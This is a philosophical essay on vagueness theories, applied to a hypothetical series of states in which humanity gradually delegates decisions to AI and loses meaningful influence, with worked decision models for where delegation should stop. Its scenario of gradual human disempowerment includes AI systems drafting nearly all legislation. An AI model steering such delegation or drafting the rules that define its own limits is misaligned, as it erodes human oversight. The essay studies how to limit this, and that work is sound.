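The philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks that truth itself comes in degrees. He bases this on a definition of vagueness that Williams (2011) sets out in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*. It counts a word as vague if statements that apply it to very similar things are always very similar in respect of truth. States 49 and 50 differ by one kind of decision, so "this is a catastrophe" should be almost as true of one as of the other. Epistemicists break this rule because they think the statement jumps from false to true at a single step. Standard supervaluationists break it too, because they think the statement jumps from false to indeterminate at state 41. In a degree theory, no step needs to change the statement's degree of truth by more than 0.05.

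Smith keeps the lower-value rule for "and", but changes the definition of validity to keep classical logic as well. An argument is valid if, whenever its premises are more than 0.5 true, its conclusion is at least 0.5 true. "State 50 is a catastrophe or state 50 is not" can never fall below 0.5, so it still counts as a logical truth. He also treats "if A, then B" as "not-A or B". The steps from state 49 to 50 and from state 50 to 51 are then only 0.5 true, which is too low to reason from, so the paradoxical reasoning stops in the middle of the penumbra. But as Keefe says, Smith can no longer explain why every step is appealing by saying that it is nearly true.

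Keefe also objects that the definition allows large drops in truth between premise and conclusion. For example, it allows an inference from "state 41 is not a catastrophe", which is true to degree 0.95, to the logical truth about state 50, which is true to degree 0.5. Williams objects that we should normally be certain of logical truths, but on Smith's account of belief we should be only half-confident in this one. Williams also finds half-true contradictions implausible, and recommends degrees based on sharpenings to anyone who agrees.

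### How far to believe a borderline statement

Smith holds that a person's degree of belief in a statement should be its expected degree of truth. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the formula. For each situation that might be the actual one, multiply its probability by the degree of truth that the statement would have in it, and add up the results:

degree of belief in S = P(w₁) × S(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ)

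For example, an inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that her society is in state 44 and a 20% chance that it is in state 52. "This is a catastrophe" has degree 0.2 in state 44 and 0.6 in state 52, so she should believe it to degree 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. If she knew the state, her degree of belief would equal the degree of truth. If the only possibilities were clear cases, such as states 30 and 70, her degree of belief would equal the probability of state 70.

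Smith wants a single figure because a person can act in only one way at a time. Nobody can back slowly away from a barking dog and run from it screaming at once, so Smith concludes that a person's tendency to act as if the dog were dangerous has a single strength, whether the doubt comes from vagueness or from missing facts.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks that vagueness calls for its own kind of partial belief. MacFarlane illustrates how it differs from the ordinary kind with two coins. If both are fair and someone is about to toss them, we should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. But if the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, someone who has looked at them closely might half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old.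 It doesn't seem irrational to also half-believe that both are true, so here the degrees do not multiply.

The same seems to hold for influence. Someone could half-believe that people have lost meaningful influence over the economy, half-believe that they have lost it over culture, and half-believe that they have lost both. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, treats this as a new objection to epistemicism. If borderline cases were only a matter of hidden facts, degrees of belief about them should multiply as they do for the coin tosses.

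Smith can accept these examples, since his degrees follow the lower-value rule when no facts are missing. He and Schiffer disagree about whether people have one kind of partial belief or two. It helps to test this with another inspector, who thinks there is a 28% chance that her society is in state 70 and a 72% chance that it is in state 30. Her degree of belief that its state is a catastrophe is 0.28, the same as the first inspector's. But an audit that revealed the state would give her a clear yes or no, while the first inspector would learn only that "this is a catastrophe" was 0.2 or 0.6 true, so she has a much better reason to pay for the audit. The paper *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues for the same general conclusion, that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can decide differently.

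Keefe also objects that if two people know all the facts about a man's height, Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief that he is tall, equal to the actual degree of truth. But one may simply be more generous with the word than the other. A minister and a union leader who both know everything about state 50 could differ in the same way, and a theory of what people actually believe has to allow for that.

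MacFarlane points out that the trouble with "and" returns in Schiffer's account, because Schiffer uses Łukasiewicz's rules for beliefs about borderline cases. Under those rules, someone should believe to degree 0.45 that state 50 is a catastrophe and state 51 is not. MacFarlane also constructs a case in which a person is unsure both how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is. Schiffer's rules give "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and its negation degrees of belief that add up to 0.97, though his basic law requires 1.

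Wright raises a dilemma for Schiffer's further claim that vagueness consists in this kind of belief. If a word's meaning is what makes people form such beliefs, the word was already vague and the belief is only an effect. If not, a neurological disorder might give someone such a belief about anything, such as whether it will snow tomorrow. These objections don't undermine the distinction between two sorts of doubt, which MacFarlane finds compelling even though the rules are incomplete. Keefe doubts that any tidy system of degrees will fit. People asked whether a borderline case is F may say that they don't know, that it neither is nor isn't, or that it is "F-ish", and she sees no reason to turn each answer into a number.

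### Why 0.5 and not 0.51?

Critics of degree theories often complain that assigning a single number to every vague statement is far too precise. Smith (2018) takes up the complaint himself in *Problems of Precision in Bayesian Epistemology and Fuzzy Theories of Vagueness*. Epistemicists could not explain how usage picks out one cut-off from twenty, and degree theorists seem to need usage to pick out an exact value, to any number of decimal places, for each of nineteen borderline states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's verdict that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

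The same entry suggests a reply, which is that repeating a bad idea can produce a good model. A straight line is a poor model of a circle, and a triangle is not much better, but polygons with more and more sides come very close. On this view, the exact value 0.5 is a by-product of the model, like the corners of the polygon, and only the gradual rise represents anything in the use of "catastrophe". The entry adds that this success would not show that circles are really polygons, and presumably it would not show that truth really comes in exact numerical values.

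According to Williams, Smith's own answer is that usage leaves many assignments of degrees acceptable. One assignment might give state 50 a degree of 0.45 and another 0.55, with no fact about which is right. For Smith, vagueness is the smooth change within each assignment, so he does not count this lack of a fact as vagueness. Dietz (2019), in *Vagueness and Rationality in Language Use and Cognition*, reports that Smith accepts that the objection works against basic fuzzy theories.

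The solution to the paradox does not need exact values. Any assignment of degrees has to rise from 0 in state 40 to 1 in state 60, so the shortfalls of the twenty steps add up to 1. The individual shortfalls can vary in size, as long as none is large.

However, a set of acceptable assignments closely resembles a set of sharpenings, and a supervaluationist could ask why each assignment needs degrees as well. Smith would answer that his assignments avoid the sudden jump found in every sharpening. Williams also thinks Smith has not fully answered the charge of doublethink, which is that degree theorists use classical logic to describe a language for which they say it is unsuitable. Smith replies that his own theoretical terms are not vague, but Williams argues that theorists have to use ordinary vague words to say what the words of a language mean.

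### Several kinds of influence

The delegation series puts all states in one order, so it is at least possible to give each a single number. But real societies can lose influence over the economy, culture and politics at different rates. Dietz summarises a proposal by Timothy Grinsell, who treats vague words as having several dimensions and compares combining those dimensions to combining voters' preferences. Majorities of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and comparisons of how disempowered countries are could form a similar cycle.

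| Rank by influence lost | Economy | Culture | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Least | C | A | B |

Country A could lose more than B in two of three respects, B more than C in two, and C more than A in two. If losing more in most respects made "this is a catastrophe" truer, the sentence would be truer of A than of B, truer of B than of C, and truer of C than of A. Degrees of truth can't be ordered that way if they are numbers.

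A degree theorist can reply that counting respects is crude because it ignores the size of each loss. A weighted average never produces such a circle. But it requires a common scale to equate losing half of people's influence over culture with some definite loss of influence over the economy, and nobody has such a scale. Ana and Ben, who weighted the same figures differently, would assign the same society different degrees.

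Smith's answer to the precision objection could help here too, though extending it to delegation is an inference. A degree theorist could accept every reasonable set of weights instead of choosing one. If one country has lost more than another in all three respects, "this is a catastrophe" is at least as true of the first country on every set. If it has lost more in one respect and less in another, the answer may depend on the weights, and then the statement is not truer of either country. It need not be equally true of both, since one country could lose a little more influence over culture and the answer could still depend on the weights. The theory would then give only a partial ranking of societies, which is less than one might expect from numerical degrees but probably closer to what people can judge.

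### Truth, badness and probability

A degree of truth measures how far a word applies to a state, and the state's value may not change in step with it. A reader could easily take a briefing that put state 50 at "0.5" to mean that state 50 is half as bad as a full catastrophe. If most of the harm comes between states 70 and 75, "this is a catastrophe" is already fully true before the worst begins, and state 50 is hardly worse than state 40. Value can also be lost before the word fully applies. In an example Keefe borrows from Edgington, a person who wants coffee may have no wish at all for a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, so something can be half coffee and satisfy none of the desire. Similarly, someone who cares above all about clearly keeping human influence might think state 50 almost as bad as state 60.

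It is a mistake to read a degree of truth of 0.5 as a 50% chance. Wright explains why with a parade of soldiers, each slightly shorter than the one before. An onlooker who cannot measure them may say that the later men are less likely to be over five foot ten. It would be odd to say that they are less likely to be tall, as if there were some further fact about their tallness left to discover. If everyone already knows exactly what state 50 is like, degree theorists cannot speak of a 50% chance that it is a catastrophe, but epistemicists can, because they believe there is such a further fact.

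Degree of truth and probability differ most when a disaster is certain but has not yet begun. In the variant of the series where competition drives every society from state 35 to state 100, people in state 35 may live well. "This is a catastrophe" may then be true to degree 0 in that state, even though the probability that a catastrophe will follow is 1.

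## Deciding one step at a time among borderline states

A parliament in state 50 may know that "this is a catastrophe" is true to degree 0.5, or true on 10 of 20 sharpenings, but its next vote on delegation must still either pass or fail. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how people should act when something that matters to them is indeterminate and no further facts could settle it. He uses the supervaluationist's sharpenings but takes no position on whether indeterminate statements lack a truth value.

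### Alpha's investment

Williams borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and a man called Omega will come out. The Cabinet changes people just enough to make it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers him a contract under which he pays about 100 dollars now and Omega later receives thousands. If Alpha refuses, he can spend the money on a last party. Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years after it, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party.

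| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an ordinary 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. With the Cabinet, however, he already knows everything that will happen to the bodies and minds involved. Unless epistemicism is right, there is no hidden fact about his survival that could have a probability.

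Williams imagines repeating the offer many times, with duplicates of Alpha or with Alpha's memory wiped after each trial, and varying the amount that Omega receives. Four patterns could emerge:

- **Universal acceptance:** Alpha always invests, however little Omega receives.
- **Universal rejection:** Alpha never invests, however much Omega receives.
- **Threshold:** Alpha invests whenever the payment exceeds a certain amount, and never when it is lower.
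- **Inconstancy:** Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes refuses, even when the payment is the same.

Suppose a self-interested person should care about Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha never invests, he gives Omega's welfare no weight, which would be right only if he were not Omega. If he always invests, he acts as if he were Omega. Either way, he treats the question of whether he is Omega as settled, although it is indeterminate.

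A threshold makes sense for an epistemicist, who can multiply the payment by the probability that Alpha survives, and for a degree theorist, who can multiply it by the degree to which he survives. Philosophers who keep classical logic but reject both hidden facts and degrees of truth are left with inconstancy. Williams offers this argument as a reason to explore inconstancy, not as a proof, and he doubts that every kind of indeterminacy calls for the same response.

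### Caprice and Randomize

To show how inconstancy could be rational, Williams represents Alpha's state of mind as a set of belief-and-desire pairs, one for each sharpening. If a sharpening counts Omega as Alpha, Alpha should be certain that he will survive and want the money. If it doesn't, he should be certain that he won't survive and prefer the party. Alpha is undecided between these states of mind, which is different from being 50% confident that he will survive.

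A rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson named Caprice permits an act if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject. But Caprice would also permit him to follow the same sharpening every time, or to invest only when the payment was large. Williams therefore adds a rule called Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, with the chance of each act matching the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If investing is best on half of them, he should have a 50% chance of investing.

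Alpha should simply pick an option, as people do between two equally good cupcakes, rather than toss a coin. Suppose the broker pays him an extra +1 to let a coin decide. If Omega is Alpha, tossing is worth +56, less than the +100 from investing. If Omega is not Alpha, tossing is worth −94, worse than the −90 from rejecting. Tossing is best on neither sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

The same reasoning rules out many compromises. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A doctor who simply didn't know which was true might sensibly hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment. But in a true borderline case, no sharpening makes the cheap treatment best, so the doctor has to choose either the expensive treatment or none.

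Williams's *Classicism and Indeterminacy* makes a similar point about belief. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden patch is clearly red and a 50% chance that it is borderline. On a sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, one should be certain that the patch is red, and on a sharpening that does not, one should be 50% confident. A confidence of 75% is wrong on both sharpenings, but it is what Smith's formula for expected degree of truth gives if the borderline shade is red to degree 0.5.

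### Keeping later choices in line with earlier ones

Both rules cause problems when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the contract. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth +5.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Cancel it | +5 | −95 |

Cancelling is permitted when considered alone, because it is the best choice if Omega is not Alpha. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with +5 or −95, which is worse on every sharpening than the +10 or −90 he could have had by rejecting the first offer. If he made each choice at random, with independent 50% chances, he would make this mistake a quarter of the time.

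Williams concludes that the rules should apply to whole courses of action. Alpha could in principle pick a sharpening at the outset and follow it in every situation that might arise, but nobody can make such a complete plan. Williams instead has him start with all the sharpenings and, whenever he acts, strike out those on which the act was not permissible. He makes his next choice using only the sharpenings that remain. Once he has invested, only sharpenings that count Omega as Alpha are left, so he has to turn down the refund.

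### The forced march

Making a statement is also an act, so Williams applies the rules to speech. He assigns +1 to asserting something true and −1 to asserting something false. In the delegation series, a speaker who followed Randomize would have a 1 in 20 chance of affirming "state 49 is not a catastrophe and state 50 is" and a 19 in 20 chance of denying it. The same is true of the other nineteen possible cut-offs. This would explain why people reject nearly every proposed cut-off. But they would never accept that all twenty denials are true together, because that is false on every sharpening.

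The score also matters in a forced march. Williams's example has 99 borderline colour patches and 100 possible cut-offs between red and not red. The same calculation works for the twenty cut-offs in the delegation series. Suppose a parliament votes before each transfer on whether the next state would be a catastrophe, and goes ahead only if it decides that the state would not be one.

State 41 is not a catastrophe on 19 of the 20 sharpenings, so the parliament has a 19/20 chance of passing it. If the parliament passes it, it strikes out the sharpening with the cut-off at 40/41, which leaves 19. State 42 is not a catastrophe on 18 of those, so its chance of passing is 18/19. In general, if the parliament has passed every earlier state, its chance of passing borderline state n is (60 − n)/(61 − n).

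| State | Chance of passing if judged on its own | Chance of passing after all earlier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 91% |
| 55 | 25% | 83% |
| 57 | 15% | 75% |
| 59 | 5% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |

Members who considered state 57 on its own would call it a catastrophe 17 times out of 20. If they had already voted that states 41 to 56 were not catastrophes, they would call state 57 one only one time in four. They would know the same facts about state 57 in both cases, but their earlier votes would have ruled out most of the cut-offs that make it a catastrophe.

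Few parliaments would get that far. In the model, all twenty stopping places are equally likely, so half the parliaments would refuse a transfer by the vote on state 50, and only 3 in 20 would pass state 57.

The results change if the march runs backwards. Suppose a commission starts at state 60, a clear catastrophe, and works down, asking whether each state is still a catastrophe. It has a 19/20 chance of saying yes to state 59. If it has said yes to every state down to 44, it has a 3/4 chance of saying yes to state 43. At state 50, a parliament that has judged every earlier state not to be a catastrophe has a 10/11 chance of saying "not a catastrophe", and a commission that has called every later state a catastrophe has a 10/11 chance of saying "catastrophe". Under Williams's rules, neither would be making a mistake.

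If real reviewers behaved at all like this, a long record of approvals would be weak evidence that the next transfer was safe, because each approval would make the next more likely. Suppose instead that a new panel judged each state and was not bound by earlier verdicts, and that one adverse verdict stopped delegation for good. The chance of passing state 50 would fall from 50% to about 3%, and delegation would more likely than not stop by the vote on state 45.

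However, new panels would stop delegation earlier only because a single refusal was final. If a ministry could resubmit a refused transfer to new panels until one agreed, it would eventually reach state 59.

All these figures come from a model, and nobody has observed parliaments voting through such a series. Williams notes that the stopping places are evenly spread because every cut-off gets the same weight. With different weights, the stopping places could cluster around state 50 or anywhere else in the penumbra.

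### Williams's doubts about the model

Williams is not sure that the model describes how people behave in a forced march. The chances it assigns near the end may be too high, because someone who sees a distinctly orange patch might refuse to call it red, whatever they have said about earlier patches.

People also tend to take back recent verdicts. Once they have called a patch "not red", they often go back and say the same of the last few patches they had called red. Diana Raffman discussed this behaviour in 1994. It does not fit easily into Williams's model, which keeps verdicts consistent by preventing such reversals.

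A parliament that refused to enter state 55 might likewise decide that states 52 to 54 had been catastrophes too. Relabelling a colour patch does no harm, but if state 52 was a catastrophe, humanity had already lost its influence for good by the time the parliament changed its mind. Before approving a state, reviewers therefore have reason to consider whether they would still approve it after refusing one slightly further on.

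Williams was impressed that the model reproduces the pressure to keep giving the same answer, although he had designed it for a different problem.

### Elga's puzzle about waiting

The philosopher Adam Elga found a more serious difficulty. Suppose the broker gives Alpha a third option, to take a few dollars (worth +1) and face the same choice again in five minutes. Waiting seems obviously right, since Alpha is paid for it and loses neither of his original options.

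But Alpha knows that he follows Randomize, so he expects a 50% chance of investing later. Waiting therefore has the same values as tossing the coin, +56 and −94, and is best on neither sharpening. Caprice forbids waiting, even though it could lead to the best result available on either sharpening, which is +101 from investing later if Omega is Alpha and −89 from rejecting later if he is not.

Williams agrees that Alpha should wait, and looks for a way to make the theory permit it. One reply is that Alpha can decide now to wait and then invest, or to wait and then reject. This works for Elga's example. It doesn't work for harder versions, in which waiting leads to a new offer only if some unlikely event occurs, such as a vote in a special session of the United Nations, because people do not plan for every such event.

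Another reply is to judge each step by whether it belongs to a complete plan that is best on some live sharpening. All such plans begin with waiting, so Alpha need not choose among them yet. Williams thinks this position is stable but has a drawback, because people normally explain their choices by their current beliefs and desires, not by plans that nobody could work out in full.

He is more attracted to a proposal he calls mind-making. If it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, it is also indeterminate what Alpha would rationally do after waiting. Suppose Alpha assumes that he will act rationally. On a sharpening that counts Omega as Alpha, he should then be certain that he will invest, so waiting is worth +101. On a sharpening that does not, he should be certain that he will reject, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now the best option on both sharpenings.

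On this proposal, when Alpha finally acts, he forms a new belief about whether he is Omega, although he has no grounds for choosing that belief over its opposite. Williams admits this is controversial and does not want the whole framework to depend on it.

Neither of the last two replies makes it permissible to toss the coin, because Alpha has no choice to make after the toss. Tossing the coin would not make up his mind either, so if he invested because of the result, he would have no reason to refuse the refund afterwards. Similarly, a parliament that drew lots over state 50 would not have decided how to treat state 51.

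### Moral decisions without a settled answer

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams extends mind-making from self-interest to morality. In his example, someone says something at a party that is a borderline case of promising to vote for Mary. Her rival, Fred, turns out to have much better policies. The speaker ought to vote for Mary if the words were a promise, and for Fred if they were not. All the facts about the party are known, but they do not settle whether the words were a promise.

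Williams proposes that an act is permissible, for the purpose of deciding, if it is not determinately wrong. The voter may therefore choose either candidate. A neutral critic could not condemn the vote for Fred, because that would require assuming that the words were a promise, which is unsettled. But a voter who decides that the words were not a promise has to treat similar words the same way next time.

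Williams argues that this does not give people permission to be careless in borderline cases, because arbitrary judgements are an unreliable way of doing the right thing. A voter who decides that the words were a promise must admit that the same process could easily have led to the opposite decision, which the voter now considers wrong. A moral person will therefore avoid having to make such judgements where possible. In Williams's example, someone who has promised to bring something blue to a bower bird, and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon.

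A parliament in state 40 has an option like the spoon, because it can refuse the next transfer and stay in a state that is clearly not a catastrophe. A parliament in state 50 that cannot take back any decisions has only borderline states to choose from, so it would have to make a judgement that a parliament in state 40 could have avoided.

Williams also considers the natural rule for a degree theorist, which is to choose the act for which "this is permissible" has the highest degree of truth. This rule selects the spoon without any appeal to reliability. Williams thinks it is the most promising rule for theories that give up classical logic, but he does not finally choose between it and mind-making.

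### Boundaries that move

In Williams's model, people's earlier answers rule out possible boundaries. Contextualists instead explain the pressure in a forced march by proposing that the range of things a vague word applies to changes as people use the word.

Delia Graff (2000), who later published as Delia Graff Fara, gives an influential version in *Shifting Sands*. She objects that neither Fine's supervaluationism nor Williamson's epistemicism explains why people find the premise of the paradox so convincing. Her explanation is that when two things are very similar and the similarity is salient (roughly, people are actively considering it), a vague word applies to both or to neither.

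Someone who asks whether the boundary of "catastrophe" lies between states 49 and 50 has to compare the two states. The comparison makes their similarity salient, so the boundary is not between them at that moment. It may lie between states 45 and 46, but it moves again if the person turns to those states. Graff writes that the boundary "can never be where we are looking". Each step of the paradox is true while people consider it, although the steps are never all true at once.

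Graff illustrates this with an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another. She receives a canvas that fades from red to orange and decides to cut it in two. If she cuts quickly, she can hang the halves in separate rooms and truly say that one is red and the other orange. But if she considers each possible cut, she will find the colours on either side too similar to separate.

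To explain why similarity matters, Graff proposes that vague words depend on people's interests. "Tall" means roughly "having significantly more height than is typical", and what counts as significant depends partly on what people care about. If someone spills a few grains while making coffee, the amount in the scoop changes but is the same for present purposes, because replacing the grains isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, a government might treat states 49 and 50 as the same for most purposes.

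The phrase "meaningful influence" seems to depend on interests too. If people who had handed over many decisions came to care less about making them, they might set a lower standard for meaningful influence, and the catastrophe would start at a later state. Graff's theory would limit how much later, because she holds that clear cases stay fixed whatever standard people use. A change of interests could make state 55 count as safe, but not state 60.

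Raffman's version concerns pairs. As Graff reports it, if one patch in a series looks red, then the next one does too, insofar as people judge the two together. A reviewer who always compared a proposed state with the present one would then never find a difference in status. One who compared each proposed state with state 0 would not be judging neighbours as a pair, and might find a place to stop. (Neither philosopher discusses delegation, so this is only a possible application.)

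In his 2006 book *Vagueness in Context*, Stewart Shapiro tracks verdicts with a conversational score, and Williams modelled his own score on Shapiro's. The main difference is that contextualists such as Shapiro let what a word applies to change during the conversation. Jason Stanley objected that people judging a series of coloured patches naturally say "this one is red, and this one is too", and that "too" would be out of place if "red" had come to stand for a different property between the two verdicts.

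Graff can partly avoid this objection, because on her view a word can keep standing for the same interest-dependent property while the things that have that property change. Stanley also criticises her version in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites* (2003), arguing that it would make the truth of a statement depend on when one evaluates it. Raffman defended contextualism in reply in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness* (2005).

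### Vagueness as indecision

In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane tries to keep the flexibility of contextualism without letting the property change. He imagines a new worker in an apple-sorting plant. A grid on the conveyor belt shows the size of every apple, so when the supervisor points to an apple 84 millimetres across and says "that's a large one", the worker learns nothing about its size. In MacFarlane's view, the supervisor is proposing a plan to count apples of at least that size as large. If the worker accepts the plan, they still haven't decided whether an 83-millimetre apple counts as large, and they can settle that later while still talking about the same property.

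On this account, people dislike sharp cut-offs for practical reasons. MacFarlane gives the example of a college that wants to admit between 90 and 100 students. If someone proposed an exact minimum score before anyone had read all the applications, the staff would sensibly refuse, because they might need to adjust it later. But if the workers at the apple plant needed an exact rule, the supervisor could reasonably draw the line between 83 and 84 millimetres, which is consistent with the meaning of "large".

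MacFarlane explains the forced march similarly. Once people have accepted one classification as reasonable, they can reject the next as unreasonable only if the small difference between them matters for some purpose. Philosophers' examples usually include no such purpose. A parliament that wants to preserve human influence does have a purpose, but one more kind of decision may still matter too little to it to justify stopping at one state and not the next.

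Under standard supervaluationism, a minister who says "state 50 is not a catastrophe" has asserted something that is not true. Under MacFarlane's theory, she has instead proposed that people count state 50 as safe, and they can accept or refuse.

In a companion paper, also titled *Vagueness as Indecision*, Williams asks which of these plans people ought to accept. Sometimes the purpose settles the matter. If a recipe says to add sugar when whipped egg whites are just stiff, cooks should treat them as stiff at the point that produces good meringues. It would be perverse to keep asking whether they were really stiff. In the apple plant, a local convention is enough, and another plant can have a different one.

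Williams thinks conventions cannot settle questions with higher stakes. He imagines that a criminal splits into two people, each with some claim to be the original. An independent Wales has a custom of punishing whichever of them the police catch first, while an independent Scotland punishes the one who more closely continues the original person. Even if everyone in a country follows its custom consistently, we can still ask whether it is right to imprison the person it selects. Williams holds that moral considerations take priority over local custom, but he leaves open whether they favour punishing both people, neither, or each in part.

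"Catastrophe" seems closer to the criminal's case than to the apples. A government could instruct every ministry to count state 55 as safe, and officials could apply the instruction without confusion. People could still object that doing so was wrong, given what they stood to lose. They might also object to how the instruction arose, since AI systems draft nearly all legislation by state 50 and would probably have drafted this instruction too.

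## What each theory implies for limits on delegation

People who objected to an instruction to count state 55 as safe would need to say where the government should have stopped. Suppose a parliament in state 40 must decide in advance how far delegation may go. Each step from state 40 to state 60 brings a benefit of 4, later steps bring none, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. These figures are invented. The philosophers who developed the theories did not apply them to delegation, so the results are inferences from their views.

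### One choice under three theories

An epistemicist believes that one of the twenty steps crosses a hidden line. If she has no reason to think any step more likely than the others to cross it, she gives each a probability of 1 in 20, so each step has an expected loss of 5 and a benefit of only 4. Going to state 50 would bring a benefit of 40 and an expected loss of 50, and going to state 60 would bring a benefit of 80 and an expected loss of 100, so she stops at state 40.

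A degree theorist, who doesn't believe in a hidden line, might hold that the loss from a state is 100 times the degree to which it is a catastrophe. The loss from state 50 is then 50, and each step adds 0.05 to the degree and 5 to the loss. These numbers are the same as the epistemicist's, so the degree theorist also stops at state 40.

A supervaluationist considers the twenty sharpenings separately. If the cut-off is between states 47 and 48, the best plan is to stop at state 47, with seven benefits and no catastrophe. Each stopping place from 40 to 59 is best on exactly one sharpening, so the parliament may choose any of them under Caprice, the rule that permits whatever is best on at least one sharpening. It may not go to state 60, which scores −20 on every sharpening and is never best. A more cautious supervaluationist could judge each plan by its worst result on any sharpening. That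 is 0 for state 40, −96 for state 41 and −20 for state 60, so she too would stop at state 40.

A small change in the benefit reverses most of these results. If each step is worth 6, the epistemicist and the degree theorist make a net gain of 1 at every step, so both go on to state 60 and finish with 120 − 100 = +20. The cautious supervaluationist does the same, because state 60 now gives +20 on every sharpening, while state 40 gives 0. Under Caprice, the parliament may stop anywhere from 44 to 60. It can't stop earlier because, if the cut-off is at 43/44 or before, stopping just short of it brings at most 18, which is less than the parliament would get by accepting the catastrophe and collecting all twenty benefits.

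| Way of deciding | Benefit of 4 per step | Benefit of 6 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicist with equal credence in each cut-off | Stop at 40 | Go on to 60 |
| Degree theorist whose losses follow degrees of truth | Stop at 40 | Go on to 60 |
| Supervaluationist using Caprice | Stop anywhere from 40 to 59 | Stop anywhere from 44 to 60 |
| Supervaluationist guarding against the worst sharpening | Stop at 40 | Go on to 60 |

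Few people would value humanity's influence over its future at less than the benefits of twenty transfers. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10,000, each step has an expected loss of 500, so the epistemicist, the degree theorist and the cautious supervaluationist all stop at state 40, whether a step's benefit is 4 or 6. Under Caprice, however, the parliament may still stop anywhere from 40 to 59, because on the sharpening with the cut-off at 59/60, the first nineteen steps cause no loss, however large the loss from a catastrophe is. A rule that ignores the size of the loss in this way seems a poor one for setting limits on delegation.

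### An even spread and an all-or-nothing loss

The sudden switch from state 40 to state 60 depends on spreading the probability evenly, because every step then has the same expected loss and either all of them are worth taking or none is. Suppose the epistemicist thinks the line is probably near the middle, so she gives 1% to each of the five cut-offs at either end and 9% to each of the ten in between. With a benefit of 4, the first five steps are worth taking, because each has an expected loss of only 1. Each of the next ten has a net loss of 5, and the last five steps recover only part of the total. She therefore stops at state 45, as she would with a benefit of 6. A degree theorist would do the same if the degree of truth rose by 0.01 at each of the outer steps and by 0.09 at each of the middle ones.

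Weber (2019), in *The relevance of philosophical theories of vagueness to legal interpretation*, doubts that anyone is justified in assigning such probabilities. In Endicott's example of the million raves, the first legal rave might, for some odd reason, be much more likely to be among the ten loudest borderline cases than among all the others. Higher-order vagueness also means that we can't say how far into the borderline area a particular rave lies. An epistemicist who accepted this would have no probabilities to multiply, but she could still compare worst cases, and would then make the same choices as the cautious supervaluationist.

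With the all-or-nothing loss, a rule meant to avoid the worst result can recommend more delegation. Suppose each step is worth 4 and a new parliament inherits state 50, with no way to take any decisions back. The worst result of staying there is 40 − 100 = −60, since on some sharpenings state 50 is already a catastrophe. Going on to state 60 gives −20 on every sharpening, so the rule recommends going on. Caprice permits it too, because on ten of the sharpenings the catastrophe has already happened and further steps only add value. If the parliament had chosen each step itself, Williams's method would have ruled out those ten sharpenings. The epistemicist stays at state 50 because, for all she knows, the line is still ahead, and each further step loses 1 on balance.

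The idea that people have nothing left to lose is hard to accept if most of the mistreatment comes between states 70 and 75. It also assumes that the whole loss comes at the point where "catastrophe" starts to apply, whereas Hawthorne thinks value often declines smoothly. If people lose 5 at each step, whatever the result is called, the loss is the same on every sharpening. All four ways of deciding then lead to state 40 when the benefit is 4 and to state 60 when it is 6.

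*Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* (Dougherty) describes how someone might give up an all-or-nothing view. We may think there is a huge moral difference between permissibly and impermissibly ending a human life. If we learn that a microscopic change in an embryo could separate the two, we may decide that permissibility matters less than we thought. A parliament could similarly give less weight to the word "catastrophe" and more to what people lose at each stage. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (Spencer 2022) asks whether it is ever rational to want something vague for its own sake. If it is not, the parliament should judge losses by more precise facts, such as which decisions people could still take back.

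### Risk and information

The epistemicist and the degree theorist use the same numbers to describe different situations. Suppose each step is worth 6 and a treaty forbids anyone to go beyond state 50. For the epistemicist, going to state 50 is a gamble with equal chances of +60 and −40, while for the degree theorist it is a certain +10, a gain of 60 minus a known cost of 50.

If both simply maximise the average, both go to state 50. But suppose they are averse to risk and count every overall loss double. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10 to the epistemicist, and she stays at state 40. The degree theorist still goes to state 50, since he faces no risk of an overall loss. (Without the treaty, even the risk-averse epistemicist would go to state 60, where she would be certain of +20. Caution about risk does not help people who have decided that a certain catastrophe is worth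 its price.)

They would also value information about where the line is differently. With a benefit of 4, an epistemicist who knew this could stop just before the line and gain 38 on average, compared with 0 for staying at state 40. A supervaluationist or a degree theorist would see no value in having the line located.

### Maximising expected moral value

Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, argues that people cannot escape ethical vagueness and so need a way to reason about it. He presents maximising expected moral value as an attractive method. It gives definite advice even when the moral question is vague, but the advice depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

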